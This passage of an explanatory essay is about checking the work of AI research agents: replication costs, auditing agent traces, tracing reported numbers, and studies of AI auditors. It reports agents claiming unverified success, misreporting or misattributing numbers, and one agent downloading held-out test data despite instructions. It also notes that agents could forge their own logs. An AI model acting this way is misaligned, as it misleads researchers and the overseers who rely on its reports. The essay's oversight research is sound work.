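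Time and money can also prevent a proper check. The nine agents in the study by Lee and colleagues took 1,943 hours to produce their 135 papers, or about 14 hours each, and six of the 15 problems came with eight high-end graphics processors. Repeating a paper in full could take another 14 hours, whereas the judge needed about half an hour on average to inspect one along with its code and logs. Angermeir and colleagues limited themselves to $500 per study. At about $30 a run, they could repeat only part of the translation experiment, and they mention another study in which a single run could cost $600. If people run smaller versions instead, honest results will fail to replicate more often, so a failure will be weaker evidence of fabrication.

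A replicating agent may also make the same mistake as the original. For example, if a medical data set records a missing age as 99, an agent may treat these entries as real 99-year-olds. Another copy of the same model may well do so too, and the two will then agree on a wrong answer. Human laboratories that all relied on the same incomplete recipe tended to fail together, but copies of one model can also wrongly confirm each other's results.

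Lee and colleagues describe how a check can repeat the error it was meant to catch. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its program for launching the experiments included only one size. It then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments from the first. The second program reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete, although four of the planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. A replicator who began with the same list would have missed the same four experiments.

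Using a model from another company, or giving the replicator only the paper and the raw data, should make shared mistakes less likely. Neither step can rule them out, because different models learn from much of the same text and use the same software libraries.

Agents have one clear advantage over the human replicators in the fraud cases, because an agent's competence is easier to measure. Much as Weber's critics tested their detectors with artificial pulses, someone could give a replicating agent a few hundred results known to be sound and count how many it fails to repeat. They could also include results they had falsified themselves and count how many it catches. This would replace the 30% and the 90% with measured rates, at least for papers similar to those in the test.

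## Checking an AI agent's records instead of its results

Vogt had Spector's gels, Ninov's colleagues had the data tapes, and Ryu knew who was left in Hwang's laboratory. For a research agent, the nearest equivalent to this evidence is its trace, the stored record of its commands, their outputs, the files it wrote and the messages it sent. Software can save all of this automatically while the agent works. An investigator with a complete trace can check much more than the Beasley committee could, because Schön had deleted his data files.

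An AI agent that works alone has no colleague to notice that an experiment never took place, so somebody has to read the trace of its actions. Because a trace can run to tens of thousands of lines, another AI system often does most of the reading.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether such an auditor needs the trace. The AI auditors looked for four faults in automated research, including data leakage (letting information from the test data into the training) and reporting only the most flattering of many results. With only the paper, they did about as well as chance. With the logs and code, they did significantly better on all four faults, because the logs contain results the paper leaves out and the code can show where test data got in.

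### Following a number back to its run

Suppose that a table in an agent's paper gives 91.3% as the accuracy of a new method for classifying chest X-rays, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The trace contains four runs:

| Run | Method | Seed | How it ended | Logged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 1 | Finished | 88.2% |
| 2 | New | 1 | Finished | 89.6% |
| 3 | New | 2 | Finished | 88.7% |
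| 4 | New | 3 | Ran out of memory | None |

An auditor starts with the table's row, column and caption, which identify the number as an average for the new method. That points to runs 2, 3 and 4. Run 4 crashed, so no average over three runs exists, and the two finished runs average about 89.2%. To bring the average up to 91.3%, run 4 would have had to score:

3 × 91.3 − 89.6 − 88.7 = 95.6%

The auditor then searches the other files in case 91.3% came from a different data set or an earlier paper. If the number appears nowhere, the table entry matches no logged output. The agent might still have restarted run 4 and forgotten to save the result, but a complete trace would include the restart command. If that command is missing too, an honest source for the number is very hard to think of.

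If the paper had reported 89.6% instead, a simple search would have found that value in run 2 and accepted it, even though the reported figure is supposed to be an average of three runs.

### Misattributed numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers by hand and found that 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the rest, 158 came from the right source, 47 came from the wrong one, and six appeared nowhere in the agent's files. Those six were not clearly invented, since some came from earlier literature and the agent had apparently calculated others while writing.

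The 47 misattributed numbers included a standard deviation reported as an average error and a baseline method's score credited to the new method. One paper reported that a technique increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in the agent's files was the time, in seconds, that a step had taken.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to automate the search. It first looks for values that round to the number in the paper, then compares the words around that number with the labels on each matching value. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the label and file name, the score is:

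score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, vague labels that would overlap with almost anything. The program also repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749. It certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than all ten false values.

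One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave the match a score of 0.38 and certified the reported number. Another paper reported an experimental result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) really did come from the right source. But it also failed to certify about half of the sound numbers. It left 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers uncertified, along with 80 of the 158 sound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of:

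(46 / 53) / (80 / 158) ≈ 1.7

That is close to the 1.8 for one failed replication in the earlier example about human researchers. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, and after adjusting for this the ratio cannot be much above 1.5. A person therefore needs to check any number the program cannot trace, and the failure to trace it is no basis for an accusation.

A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Of the numbers not used to tune either method, 52 passed both, and 51 of those were sound.

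An auditor who checks only a paper's main results may overrate it. The AI judge in the original benchmark rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its headline figures more carefully than the rest.

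### Eight claims of success and no evidence

Sometimes there is no finished run to trace. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave eight tasks to agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an already old language model. The tasks included loading a set of captioned photographs and training a model on part of it. In one version of the system, the only safeguard was an instruction to the agents to reflect on and criticise their work. Those agents claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of the claims.

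In a second version, a program checked for evidence after each task, and two of the eight tasks failed. The full EviBound system also required the agents to specify beforehand which run, files and measurements would count as success. It verified seven tasks and blocked the eighth from running because its specification was faulty.

The first version's zero is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because logging was optional and Chen counted a task as verified only if the log contained a finished run with the right files. Agents that did the work without logging it would have scored no better than agents that did nothing. The full system's perfect record is also nearly automatic, since it does not report anything that fails the same check Chen used to score it.

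EviBound's check would also miss many of the misattributed numbers. It confirms that a run finished and left the required files and, if the specification requires it, that a logged measurement falls within an acceptable range. Chen describes a report that lists 94.3% accuracy when the agent's own file records 76.2%. Both numbers could easily fall within the range, so somebody would still have to compare the report with the file.

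### Finding 25 false claims among 50

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an auditor can make that comparison, using reports from three AI systems that had each built a program to classify stars whose brightness varies. One was the researchers' own system, also called DiscoveryAgent, which saves a checkpoint after every step and organises its records by research question. The others were Kosmos, a web-based AI scientist, and a general coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue.

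The team took 50 claims from each system's report and altered 25 of them, for example by raising a score, deleting a caveat or describing a validation that never happened. They did this five times per system, with a different selection of claims each time. Auditors running GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

The auditors' F1 score combines precision, the share of their accusations that were correct, with recall, the share of altered claims they caught:

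F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor who catches 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly accuses one sound claim scores 0.96. With DiscoveryAgent's trace, the auditors averaged 0.965. Their scores were lower for Kosmos and the coding agent, and fell further when weaker models did the auditing. With only the reports, the auditors averaged 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

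Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditors, who scored low when they had no trace, were probably reluctant to flag a claim without evidence. That caution is sensible, but it means that a reader who has only the report will miss most false claims.

The auditors had traces for all three systems, so their success depended partly on how easy the evidence was to find. The altered Kosmos report put the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour of light at 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught this, because the summary they consulted only pointed to another file. In the coding agent's report, the team had deleted a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three auditors missed the deletion, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

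Half the claims in this test were false, far more than most auditors would face. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly accuses 4% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 24. If a quarter of the claims are false, an accusation is correct 89% of the time. If only 2% are false, it is correct 33% of the time.

The test was also easier than catching a determined forger. The team altered the claims after the research was over, so the trace was always accurate.

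In a smaller experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors in a paper in which the team had planted 36. Four could question an AI auditor attached to the trace, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors. The other four had the paper and the code but no AI tools, and they averaged 0.25. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of the trace from the benefit of having an AI assistant, and even the people with the auditor missed about 90% of the planted errors on average.

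An AI auditor also found a real problem during the team's work on predicting the effects of protein mutations. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data, despite instructions not to. The auditor identified the round of research in which this happened, so the team restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the source and continued. Rerunning the compromised code with the downloaded files could have produced the same misleading result.

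### What a trace can miss

The trace is only as trustworthy as the process that produced it. In Ninov's case, somebody pasted an edited listing into a log file, and an agent that can write to its own logs could do the same. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that compared agents' reports with their results files and run logs. The program caught all 49 cases in which the three sources disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result.

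An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. The auditor could judge whether a result made sense, while the program could only check whether the records agreed. A separate logging program that the agent cannot alter would make this kind of forgery harder. Rerunning the code would expose a false result that the code never produces.

Auditors also flag sound work. Dong had an AI auditor examine scientific code that had either passed or failed tests written by scientists. In a single reading, it flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. Combining eight readings raised these figures to 73% and 36%, which made a flag weaker evidence of a fault, as the likelihood ratio fell from about 3.1 to 2.0. Some of the flagged programs counted as correct may have had real faults that the tests missed.

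Ding and colleagues found that many traces are missing. Others are too unwieldy to use. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark that had released its files, but their program could not process 33 of the 135 submissions, nearly always because the files were too large or the search took too long. The biggest projects may therefore be the hardest to check, though they are also the most expensive to replicate.

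An agent's explanations are weaker evidence than its commands and their outputs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so their program ignores the agent's notes and checks only result files. If an agent writes that it repeated an experiment three times, an auditor should look for three runs.

Even a complete and accurate trace can record a bad experiment. In one study, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names began with "CD" as one family. Biologists give that prefix to many unrelated molecules on the surface of cells. Anyone checking the resulting numbers against the logs would have found that they matched, but the grouping undermined the conclusion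 of that round of research.

Developers could prevent much of the simpler misreporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that software insert numbers into a paper directly from the result files, so that the agent never retypes them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. Their system, XCIENTIST, links each claim to its sources, code and experiments as the research proceeds. They call an unresolved mismatch between a claim and this evidence "claim drift". Either approach should make misattribution rarer, although an agent can still insert a number from the wrong file or link a claim to the wrong experiment.

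### Which check to do first

It usually makes sense to check the records first because that takes less time than replicating the results. In the study by Lee and colleagues, an AI judge took about half an hour to inspect a paper that had taken an agent about 14 hours to produce. Suppose that half of 100 such papers misreport their results, and that an inspection flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Inspecting all 100 takes 50 hours and sends 45 papers back for correction or explanation. Replicating the other 55 at 14 hours each takes 770 hours. The total is 820 hours, compared with 1,400 to replicate all 100.

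More generally, inspecting first saves time whenever:

cost of an inspection < share of papers it removes × cost of a replication

In this example, that means half an hour against 0.45 × 14, or 6.3 hours. The difference is far greater when a replication needs a laboratory. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating hypotheses to approach zero while physical tests remain expensive. They recommend simulations as a filter before such tests, but not as a substitute for them. Inspecting records can serve as a similar filter. If the whole experiment runs in a minute, the auditor may as well rerun it without inspecting the records first.

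Ten of the 55 papers that passed inspection in this example still misreport their results, and some of the 45 that report theirs accurately will have reached false conclusions. A researcher who plans to build on any of the 55 needs a replication, ideally with new data. Repeating the work on a random sample of the papers that passed would also show how much the inspections miss.

New data can show how widely a finding holds, as in the work with DiscoveryAgent on autoimmune disease. In a type of immune cell, the agent found a link between autoimmune disease and "relay genes", which are influenced by many other genes and influence many others. The agent later looked for the same link in data from one type of non-immune cell and did not find it, and Queen and colleagues found no link in two other types. They concluded that the link is largely specific to immune cells. An audit of the first analysis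 could not have revealed this, because that analysis used only data from immune cells.

Physical experiments can leave the same kind of uncertainty. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly. Nobody could settle that question from even a perfect log of the robot's movements, because the answer depends on reliable measurements of the material.

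The records also help people judge whether a replication is independent. Queen and colleagues tested DiscoveryAgent's method for estimating galaxy distances on a sample they had meant to be separate from the original data. When they compared the two, 26.7% of the test galaxies were already in the agent's training or validation sets. Leaving those galaxies out hardly changed the results, but nobody could have checked for the overlap without the original list of galaxies.
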